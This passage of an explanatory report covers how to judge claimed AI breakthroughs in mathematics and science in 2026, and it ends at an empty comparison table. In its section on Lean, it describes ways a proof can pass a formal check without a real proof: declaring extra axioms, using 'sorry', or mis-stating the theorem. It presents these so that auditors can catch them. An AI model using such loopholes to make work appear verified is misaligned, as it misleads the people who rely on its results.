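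Formal definitions would also reduce misunderstandings. One of Qiushi's projects involved FactCC, a program that judges whether a summary agrees with its source. The instructions wrongly described it as a tool for extracting facts. The agent noticed the mistake and built something close to the real FactCC, but the judge marked that item as failed, probably because the work didn't match the instructions. A precise definition that both the agent and the judge could read would have prevented this.

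Older systems show that the approach can work in a narrow field. In the 1960s and 1970s, Stanford's DENDRAL program worked out the structures of molecules at an expert level by combining chemists' rules with a search through the possibilities. Adam's use of logic led to real findings about yeast. But people had to write down the relevant knowledge first, and King accepts that nobody could do this by hand for all of science. Language models might do much of the translation into formal statements, though they could introduce errors that would carry into the conclusions drawn from those statements. A system can also propose only hypotheses that its formal language can express, so to find a truly new principle it would have to be able to extend that language. King argues in detail for the combination but reports no test of a modern system with and without the formal parts.

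### Extra parts or better models

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, is sceptical of elaborate additions. He told The Economist that his company is betting on the Bitter Lesson, and therefore favours general systems over specialised ones. Some of Ai2's results support him. In 2025 its specialised agent Asta v0 had the highest overall score on AstaBench, 53.0%. By April 2026 the simple ReAct agent had reached 58.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Bragg and colleagues had also found that switching to GPT-5 made most of their specialised agents worse but improved ReAct.

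On the harder whole projects, though, Qiushi's elaborate workflow beat the best simple agent by 16 percentage points. The software around a model can make a big difference, but it is hard to predict whether it will help or hurt. When Bragg and colleagues ran GPT-5 in an agent that acts by writing programs, the model scored 62.8% on the simpler projects, compared with 30.0% in ReAct. On the harder projects it scored higher in ReAct, at 42.1% compared with 30.3%, although that difference could be due to chance.

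The leaderboard can't settle the disagreement because its entries differ in model, software, tools and spending at once. Researchers could instead run one model on the same 40 projects under a fixed budget, first in a simple agent and then with memory, meta-reasoning and formal checking added alone and in every combination. At Qiushi's cost of about $15 a project, running all eight versions once on each project would cost roughly $5,000.

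## Checking claimed breakthroughs in mathematics

There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but the field gives the clearest evidence of what AI systems can discover, because people can check a proof completely.

Someone judging a claimed breakthrough should ask whether the proof is correct, whether it is new, whether the problem was hard or merely neglected, and whether the method opens up further work. Software can now settle nearly all of the first question, but the others depend on people who know the field.

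### How a computer checks a proof

Long proofs can be too hard for human referees to verify fully. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls of the same size. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and could say only that they were 99% sure. Hales then started a project to have a computer check every step, which took until 2014.

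Most such projects now use Lean, a programming language created by Leonardo de Moura. A large part of Lean translates what the author wrote into a minimal logical language. A much smaller part, the kernel, then checks each step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel uses no knowledge of the subject, and the author's reputation and confidence don't affect the result.

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check that the statement is the intended one. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone enters it in Lean as "for every number *n* there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *n*, that differ by at most 2." This allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, so the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would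 correctly accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open.

A theorem's name also doesn't guarantee that it proves what the name suggests. In January 2026, users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) discussed an earlier claim about the equations of fluid flow and quoted a theorem called "no_smooth_solution". The meaning of such a theorem depends on how its author defined a solution.

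An author can also assume the hard part of a proof instead of proving it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a file may declare an extra axiom or contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. A simple command lists everything a theorem assumes, so outsiders can catch both tricks.

The kernel itself can have bugs. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, one in summer 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Running the proof through several kernels written in different programming languages guards against this, because they are unlikely to share a bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

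### The Riemann hypothesis

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for *s* > 1 is

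*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of the zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion.

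Alpöge's proof is a Lean file collection of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, with these answers to Buzzard's questions:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
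| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent comparison tools confirmed that it does |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was approximately zero. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the checks also cover a more general hypothesis, but only for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, not for every function to which mathematicians would like to extend it.

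This is stronger evidence of correctness than most published theorems have, but an explanation is still missing. Alpöge says he and Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he has not released, and no one has read the whole argument. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, found the news exciting but said people do not yet fully understand the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to its methods.

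The proof was also a collaboration between a person and an AI system. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and set the direction. The breakthrough came on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several existing methods. He said that by the final stage Claude was far ahead of him mathematically and had suggested important ideas, some in areas he did not fully understand. This fits level 2 on King's ladder of autonomy better than level 4 or 5, although Claude's contribution seems to have been much larger than "level 2" suggests.

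### Searching for earlier solutions

A kernel can verify that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Buzzard, whose own project was expected to take years, called this an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. But Claude was translating the argument Andrew Wiles published in 1995, not discovering a new one.

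The best-known false claim of novelty came in October 2025, when OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. They had relied on a public database run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which listed the problems as "open". Bloom replied that this meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim. The model had still been useful, because specialists had overlooked those papers.

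Excellent mathematicians make similar mistakes. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a post on Buzzard's blog, mentions that Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, solved problem 987 without knowing that Erdős had already done so. A search for earlier solutions therefore has to cover different terminology, other languages and remarks in papers on other subjects. If the system had access to the old solution, a rediscovery is weak evidence of ability. If it didn't, the proof is still evidence of reasoning, even though it isn't a discovery.

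### Hard problems and neglected ones

Tao helps keep a public record of AI contributions to Erdős's problems, and he has attached several warnings to it. A few of the problems have resisted decades of serious effort, while many others have had almost no attention and may yield to standard methods. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart without an expert search of the literature. Some problems are worded incorrectly, so a solver can use a loophole without answering the intended question. Companies report successes much more often than failures, so a list of solved problems doesn't show the success rate. A correct answer may add little if nobody explains how it relates to other work.

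These warnings apply to any large count, including the nine Erdős problems that Google DeepMind claimed to have solved in 2026. When Gemini attempted 700 listed problems, it seemed to produce new solutions to only five. Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems allows fairer comparisons between systems, because the budget is fixed and failures count too.

The unit-distance problem, which an OpenAI model settled in May 2026, is clearly one of the hard ones. A square grid, scaled to the right size, has surprisingly many pairs of points exactly one unit apart. In a grid with spacing 1, each interior point has only four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². It has 24 at distance √325, because 325 is the sum of two squares in three ways. The grid can then be shrunk so that the most common distance becomes one unit. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of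 the same number of points could have essentially more unit-distance pairs.

The model found one that does, using class field theory, a part of algebra that deals with more general systems of numbers. In June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, guided ChatGPT through writing a complete Lean version of the proof. Many good mathematicians had worked on the question for 80 years, so neglect can't explain the model's success. The idea of using a tool from a distant field also counts in the model's favour, though class field theory was about a century old.

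### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of liquids and gases. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. If **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *ν* its viscosity, the outside force **f** satisfies

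**f** = ∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** + ∇*p* − *ν*∇²**u**,

and the fluid can't be compressed. Written this way, the equation seems to make a breakdown easy to construct. One can choose a whirlpool that spins infinitely fast after one second and calculate the force needed to produce it. Normally that force also becomes infinite, which proves nothing of interest. The difficulty is to find a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel almost perfectly, leaving a force that stays smooth.

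On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced such a flow, a vortex that stretches as it spirals inwards. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found it in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The result proves statements C and D of Clay's official description of the problem, both of which allow an outside force.

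People chose the problem and gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents. After another group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, people moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. They also used software to pass useful ideas between groups. The agents apparently did the mathematics themselves, so this result is around level 3 on King's ladder.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Spain, who had developed a way to add up infinitely many smooth layers of flow so that the total breaks down. The combined force in their version was too rough to meet Clay's conditions, and the AI's advance was to get a breakdown with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, was thrilled by the solution but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa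 the heroes of the story. Others dispute how much OpenAI owed to unpublished work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, which OpenAI says it did not see.

De Moura said in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the Lean proof has passed checkers that members of the Lean community built themselves. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* of 11 September 2026 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". In early December, UA.News, relaying the BBC, reported that people had not yet verified the result with as much confidence as the Riemann proof.

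The version with no outside force is the purer question because the fluid has to break down by itself. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming to settle it. But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that they had not released a data file needed to check a key step, so outsiders could not confirm the claim.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says the manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. One contained a wrong sign that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements,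 hypotheses or citations.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate the error rate, because nobody could have read 722 papers in a day.

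Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If all 372 were full solutions, the success rate would be 11% with 3,000 failures and 4% with 9,000. Either rate would be remarkable for research problems, but a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the system would want to know which it was.

| Claim | Evidence by early December 2026 | Still missing |
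|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Outsiders certified the statement and the proof | A full explanation that people have read |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The Lean proof passed checkers built by outsiders | Clay's review and wider human scrutiny |
| Navier–Stokes with no outside force | A 79-page paper | The data needed to check it, at least until late November |
| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Checks on the rest, and a list of failures |

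Mathematicians disagree about how important the manuscripts are. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, rated the whole release above the Navier–Stokes proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. These opinions are compatible, since a few of the results could be outstanding and many of the rest minor or poorly written. More than two dozen Fields Medalists also signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. They object to how companies use AI, and their objection is strong mostly because the systems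 can solve the problems.

### Criteria for autonomous discovery

In April 2026, before any of these results, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman published *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, which sets out ten criteria that a fully autonomous mathematician would have to meet. The criteria require an agent to go beyond what it started with, but not beyond human knowledge.

| The agent should | Evidence from the 2026 results |
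|---|---|
| 1. Use a language that can express new theorems and concepts | Met, since Lean and ordinary mathematical writing both allow this |
| 2. Produce proofs that others can verify | Met for the results with Lean proofs |
| 3. Tell whether a theorem is new to it, meaning hard to prove from what it knows | Not shown |
| 4. Propose new theorems and prove them | Possibly met in October |
| 5. Propose new definitions and concepts | Not shown |
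| 6. Select a few of its proposals as especially interesting | Not shown |
| 7. Give reasons for the selection | Not shown |
| 8. Produce a research programme as well as a proof | Not shown, because people chose the main problems |
| 9. Have its choices validated by independent criteria | Partly met, because experts are judging results that people may have selected |
| 10. Keep making discoveries by building on its own earlier ones | Shown only within single projects |

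The fourth entry is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't said who posed the questions behind the October manuscripts. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. If the model came up with them, this would be some of the best evidence yet that AI can choose problems. OpenAI could settle this by publishing its prompts.

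Criteria 6 and 7 are harder than they look. Barkeshli and colleagues illustrate this by starting with *k* true statements and repeatedly joining them in pairs with "and", which gives roughly *k*<sup>2<sup>*j*</sup></sup> statements after *j* rounds. Ten statements become about 10¹⁶ after four rounds, all of them true and almost all worthless. A machine that produces endless correct theorems has therefore shown no judgement about which are worth having. Publishing 722 manuscripts at once left readers to do most of that selection.

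The researchers suggest that an agent could measure the value of an idea by how much it shortens other proofs. In a simple version, a definition that takes 200 symbols to write and saves 30 symbols in each of 50 proofs has a net value of 30 × 50 − 200 = 1,300. This measure would favour concepts used throughout mathematics, such as the group. But it could undervalue a new concept, because no one has yet written the proofs it will shorten. The researchers also had AI models rate existing systems against the ten criteria, but human specialists would be more convincing judges.

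### From solving problems to creating theories

Shalyt and colleagues found no case of an AI inventing a new mathematical framework, and it isn't clear that later results have changed this.

One reason to think they have is that solving a hard enough problem can require inventing a theory. Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group to work out which equations a formula can solve. The Clay institute chose its problems partly because they "challenge us to develop new structures and methods". If existing ideas had been enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, we might expect somebody to have found the proof in 167 years. The proof's method also works for all Dirichlet L-functions, so it is not a trick that fits only one problem.

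But people have sometimes settled famous problems with very little new theory. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture partly by having a computer work through thousands of cases. An AI system can try far more combinations of known methods than any person, which could explain why it succeeds where people failed. Alpöge describes his breakthrough as a combination of existing methods, and the Navier–Stokes proof extended a strategy that two people had devised. According to a summary in the digest *AI for Mathematics*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued in December 2025 that AI systems must also learn to find useful definitions, questions and research directions.

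The sceptical argument is stronger for now, at least for Navier–Stokes, where the human source of the main idea is clear. For the Riemann hypothesis, the evidence is in 17 million lines of unread code. Specialists who work through Rubinstein's guide will be able to tell whether the proof depends on a new concept. If it does, other mathematicians should soon start using that concept in their own proofs.

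## Checking claimed breakthroughs in experimental science and physics

A claim about nature can be free of contradictions and still be false, so it needs further testing, unlike a proof that Lean's kernel has correctly accepted. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), an essay by a theoretical physicist, points out that a mathematically consistent theory may describe a universe that is not ours.

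Experimenters have to repeat a result and wait to learn whether it matters, but they also have to find out why it happens. A drug that reduces scarring in a dish, for example, may do so by poisoning the cells.

Peer review is a weak substitute for this work. In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, had come from GPT-5. The paper was about whether physicists can add nonlinear terms to quantum field theory without contradicting special relativity. Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. He later added that the AI had also got the answer wrong, and posted a manuscript explaining why. If he is right, the journal's referees missed both the earlier result and the error.

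Lean is less helpful in physics than in mathematics, because a formal proof about a physical theory can be valid even if the theory doesn't describe our world. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced results on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the nuclear forces, and gave the full 1,147 pages of material to a group of outside experts, who released it about a month later. OpenAI said that one part proved the existence of a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction had no Higgs field, which is essential to the Standard Model. The outside experts had mainly checked that the Lean code matched the written claims.

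### An audit of human help

A correct finding may still owe little to the AI system that gets the credit. A judge can find out how much by asking five questions:

1. **Who chose the question?** An expert who picks a problem that is hard but within reach has already done valuable work.
2. **What unpublished findings did the system receive?** A laboratory's private results can contain most of the answer.
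3. **How many outputs did people discard?** A success is hard to interpret without this number.
4. **Who spotted the good one?** If a specialist picked it out, the system did not show that it could recognise a discovery.
5. **Are the full logs open?** Without them, outsiders have to trust the researchers' answers to the other four questions.

A result about gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei, shows how the audit works. Physicists calculate the probability of a particle interaction from a number called its amplitude. A paper released in February 2026 reported that certain gluon amplitudes are not zero. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Andrew Strominger of Harvard chose a problem the physicists had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved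 it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand.

Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who works at OpenAI, called the result in OpenAI's amplitudes paper "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". The physics blogger 4gravitons was less impressed (*About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like*, 2026). As far as the blogger could tell, senior physicists had noticed something unusual and calculated some messy results, which the AI then turned into a neat general formula. The blogger compared the AI's role to one that a coauthor of the paper had once played as a master's student, and complained that the paper made it hard to tell what the AI had done.

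The two descriptions are compatible. The model made a real contribution, but only after people had found the problem and calculated the first results. It had even more to start from in a follow-up on gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper as context. The second result is therefore evidence that the model can adapt a method, but not that it can find one.

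Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, was more open about the division of labour. His preprint concerns chiral fermions, particles that physicists find hard to simulate on a grid. In a statement quoted in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a post on Woit's blog, Craig says that he proposed the strategy and revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and that Astra led the final proof. He and his colleagues proposed tests, including verification in Lean, and Astra carried them out. This answers the first question and part of the fourth. But the statement is a summary by the person who ran the project, and it doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

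The fourth question matters because models make mistakes that only specialists notice. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described a project with Claude in *Vibe physics*, written for Anthropic's website. He found Claude impressively capable but so sloppy that he needed expert knowledge to judge its accuracy. He concluded that AI is "not doing end-to-end science yet", although he had found prompts that could get Claude to do frontier research.

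### Google's co-scientist and gene transfer

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. Some agents generate hypotheses and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates, and other agents combine or rewrite the best ones.

José Penadés's group at Imperial College London tested it on a question whose answer the group had found but not yet published. The group studies pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A cf-PICI makes its own head but has to take a tail from a phage. The question was why the same cf-PICIs turn up in different species of bacteria when a given phage usually infects only a narrow range of them.

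Penadés's group had found that the heads can pick up tails from phages that infect different species. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a new tail lets the DNA reach a new species. The researchers gave the co-scientist a short document with the question, some background and earlier papers. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and its top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

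The match is stronger evidence than a lucky guess would be, because the system gave only five answers and ranked the right one first without help. Penadés said that the other four were also sensible, and that his group had started work on one that the group had never considered.

However, *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group, whose title said that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The researchers then thought the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell, but later discovered that the elements' heads could also pick up tails outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore had to remove that same-cell restriction from a known mechanism. Penadés acknowledged that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces that the co-scientist put together.

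Putting those pieces together was useful, because the experts had taken years to do it. They may have been slow because they believed in the restriction, while the system either ignored it or never noticed it. But the question also helped, because the researchers knew it had an answer and which earlier papers were relevant. A group without that knowledge would have had to choose among many puzzles and thousands of papers.

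Humans did all the experiments, and the group had finished the decisive ones before it consulted the system. They confirm the mechanism but don't show that the co-scientist can guide a laboratory to something unknown. A study of liver scarring by Gary Peltz's group at Stanford is better evidence that it can. The co-scientist suggested three kinds of protein that drugs might target, and the group then tested existing drugs against them on lab-grown liver tissue. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in this tissue, which makes them a promising lead but not yet a treatment.

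### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group's account is right, the system was new to most scientists but not to everyone. The audit mainly needs to establish whether the group's findings reached the version of Claude that made the discovery. Claude could have seen them in the same conversation or in files it could open. It could also have been trained on them, since Anthropic trains its models on some customers' conversations if the customers allow it. If neither happened, Claude could have found the system independently, and the group's earlier work would affect who gets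 the credit but not what Claude can do.

Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing the full project log and the model's training data cutoff date. The Copenhagen group could add what it shared and when. Outsiders could then compare the records even if the two sides disagreed about credit.

To test whether the enzymes work as claimed, biochemists can purify the proteins, show that the reaction happens when all the parts are present, and then alter the part of the enzyme thought to catalyze the reaction and check that the reaction stops. A laboratory with no connection to Anthropic or Copenhagen should then repeat the experiment. Success would confirm that the enzyme system works, regardless of who thought of it first.

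### Drug candidates

Clinical trials are a stricter test because they show whether an idea works in patients. One of the AI-designed drugs that have gone furthest in trials is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar and stop working.

Insilico used one AI program to search biological data for proteins that might drive the disease, and chose one called TNIK. It used a second program to design molecules that would block TNIK. Chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules before choosing a candidate, far fewer than many drug projects need. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but using it as a target for this disease was new.

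The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, but they also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease advances.

| Group | Patients | Average change in volume | 95% confidence interval |
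|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose | 18 | +98.4 ml | +10.9 to +185.9 ml |
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to +75.6 ml |

The difference between the groups is 118.7 ml. The widths of the two intervals imply standard errors of about 44.6 and 48.9 ml, so a rough interval for the difference is

118.7 ± 1.96 × √(44.6² + 48.9²) ≈ −11 to +248 ml.

This interval just includes zero, so the apparent benefit could still be due to chance. The highest dose also had the best result of the three, and picking out the best result makes the benefit look slightly larger than it is. The trial justifies a larger, longer one but does not prove that the drug works.

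Rentosertib scores low on autonomy because people chose the disease, decided which target to pursue, made the molecules and designed the trial. The software did two bounded tasks very well, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein structures.

Robin, the biology system from Sam Rodriques's FutureHouse, did more of the reasoning, but its result is much less well confirmed. In 2025 FutureHouse reported that Robin had looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, suggested drugs and experiments, and analysed the results. It then recommended ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Ripasudil had the intended effect on cells in a dish, but that is far from showing that it can restore anyone's sight.

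### A quantum theory of gravity

Physicists have no accepted way to combine general relativity, the theory of gravity, with quantum theory, which describes matter and the other forces. The most direct approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime. This works at low energies, but more precise calculations produce infinities that the usual methods can't remove.

On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a preprint that claims to avoid them. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, gives his address as Stanford University, but he also works at OpenAI, according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*. His method has four main steps:

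1. Take a causal diamond, the region between two events. Its boundary follows light spreading out from the first event and light converging on the second.
2. Solve the conditions that general relativity imposes on the boundary, leaving only the quantities that can vary freely.
3. Turn those quantities into quantum variables.
4. Join neighbouring diamonds by adding up the contributions of all the possible states on their shared boundary.

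Chandrasekaran claims that these sums are always finite. As a check, he calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and disappear. He gets a finite answer, although expanding the same calculation in powers of *G*, the strength of gravity, produces an infinity.

This is mathematically possible, as a much simpler example shows. For any positive *G*,

∫₁<sup>∞</sup> d*x* / [*x*(1 + *Gx*)] = ln(1 + 1/*G*),

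which is about 4.6 when *G* is 0.01. If we expand first, the expression inside the integral becomes 1/*x* − *G* + *G*²*x* − …, and the integral of the first term alone is infinite. The infinity comes from the expansion, not from the original quantity. The hard question is whether Chandrasekaran's sum is the right one for gravity.

He also claims that a diamond of limited size has a finite number of possible states, and that his theory leads back to Einstein's equations at large scales. For black holes, he recovers the accepted formula for entropy, a measure of the number of hidden states,

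*S* = *A* / (4*Għ*),

where *A* is the area of the horizon, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the units make the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. He also obtains a small correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method. That check is not trivial, because Sen's value disagreed with the existing one from loop quantum gravity, a rival approach.

But Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra could both have known these answers in advance. A long derivation involves many choices, and someone who knows the target may keep revising them until the result matches it. Einstein's result for Mercury also matched a known number, but as Science 2.0 points out, he had adjusted nothing to get it. Even so, physicists still wanted a prediction of something nobody had measured.

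Chandrasekaran's theory makes no such prediction that experimenters can currently test. Xataka also notes that the theory covers only space without matter, and that one step in the argument about the diamond's states relies on reasoning that is, according to a footnote, heuristic, meaning plausible but not proved.

### Oppenheim's and Woit's responses

In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) calls the preprint the work of a serious physicist but writes that it "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. The preprint uses canonical quantisation, which starts from a classical theory and turns its variables into quantum ones. Oppenheim says that the original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s, and that the preprint solves none of the big problems from that time. In his view, it sidesteps a few and assumes away or does not mention the rest.

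One difficulty he describes is the order of multiplication. Position times momentum equals momentum times position in classical physics, but in quantum theory the two products differ by *iħ*, so one classical theory can lead to several different quantum theories. Another difficulty is that the resulting quantum theory may not lead back to general relativity.

The preprint addresses both. Chandrasekaran uses Weyl ordering, a standard rule that treats the possible orders evenly, and devotes a section to recovering Einstein's equations. But choosing a standard rule doesn't show that nature follows it, and other specialists still have to check the derivation. In an appendix, he lists five axioms, the first of which is that the theory not depend on the choice of coordinates, and argues that his construction satisfies them all. Specialists have to check that argument too.

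Oppenheim is qualified to criticize the preprint but not neutral, because he has developed a rival theory in which gravity is not quantum. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, he also asked Claude to review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems. The list adds little to his own objections until a person has confirmed the problems, because a language model asked to find faults will often report some even in a sound paper.

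Asked about the preprint in the comments on his blog, Woit called it "more OpenAI worthless slop". In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he argues that a Lean proof of something new and important guarantees that a paper contains something worthwhile, but a claim in theoretical physics does not. He said he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. When another reader objected that the preprint was clearly written and explained its ideas, Woit asked why anyone should waste time on it.

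His argument is a good reason to expect the theory to fail, but it does not show an error in the theory. He found Craig's work interesting, so he does not dismiss everything physicists do with AI. Some news reports, including IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), say that he called the preprint a "publicity stunt", but in his post that phrase refers to OpenAI's Yang–Mills release.

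Other reactions were mixed. Rzeczpospolita reports that the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in the preprint and thought it overlapped with earlier work. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck by how much material it contained, which he thought would have taken years to produce before AI.

The audit leaves large gaps. In the acknowledgements, Chandrasekaran says that he developed "several of the calculations and proofs" with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens of computing that OpenAI provided, but he does not say there which ones. In October he had described how he used AI on another paper, about black holes and information. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that for that paper he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged whether the answers mattered,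 while agents worked on calculations, alternatives and revisions. If he worked the same way on quantum gravity, the project reached at most level 2 on King's ladder of autonomy.

The 400 million tokens come to about 300 million words, at three-quarters of a word per token, and would take 20,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of this was probably the model rereading the same material, but Chandrasekaran can't have read everything it produced. Outsiders would need the logs to find out how many approaches failed and who recognised the one that seemed to work.

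### The cases compared

The table rates each case separately for importance, originality, autonomy and confirmation. "Unknown" means the public evidence described above does not settle the point.

| Case | Importance | Originality | Autonomy | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
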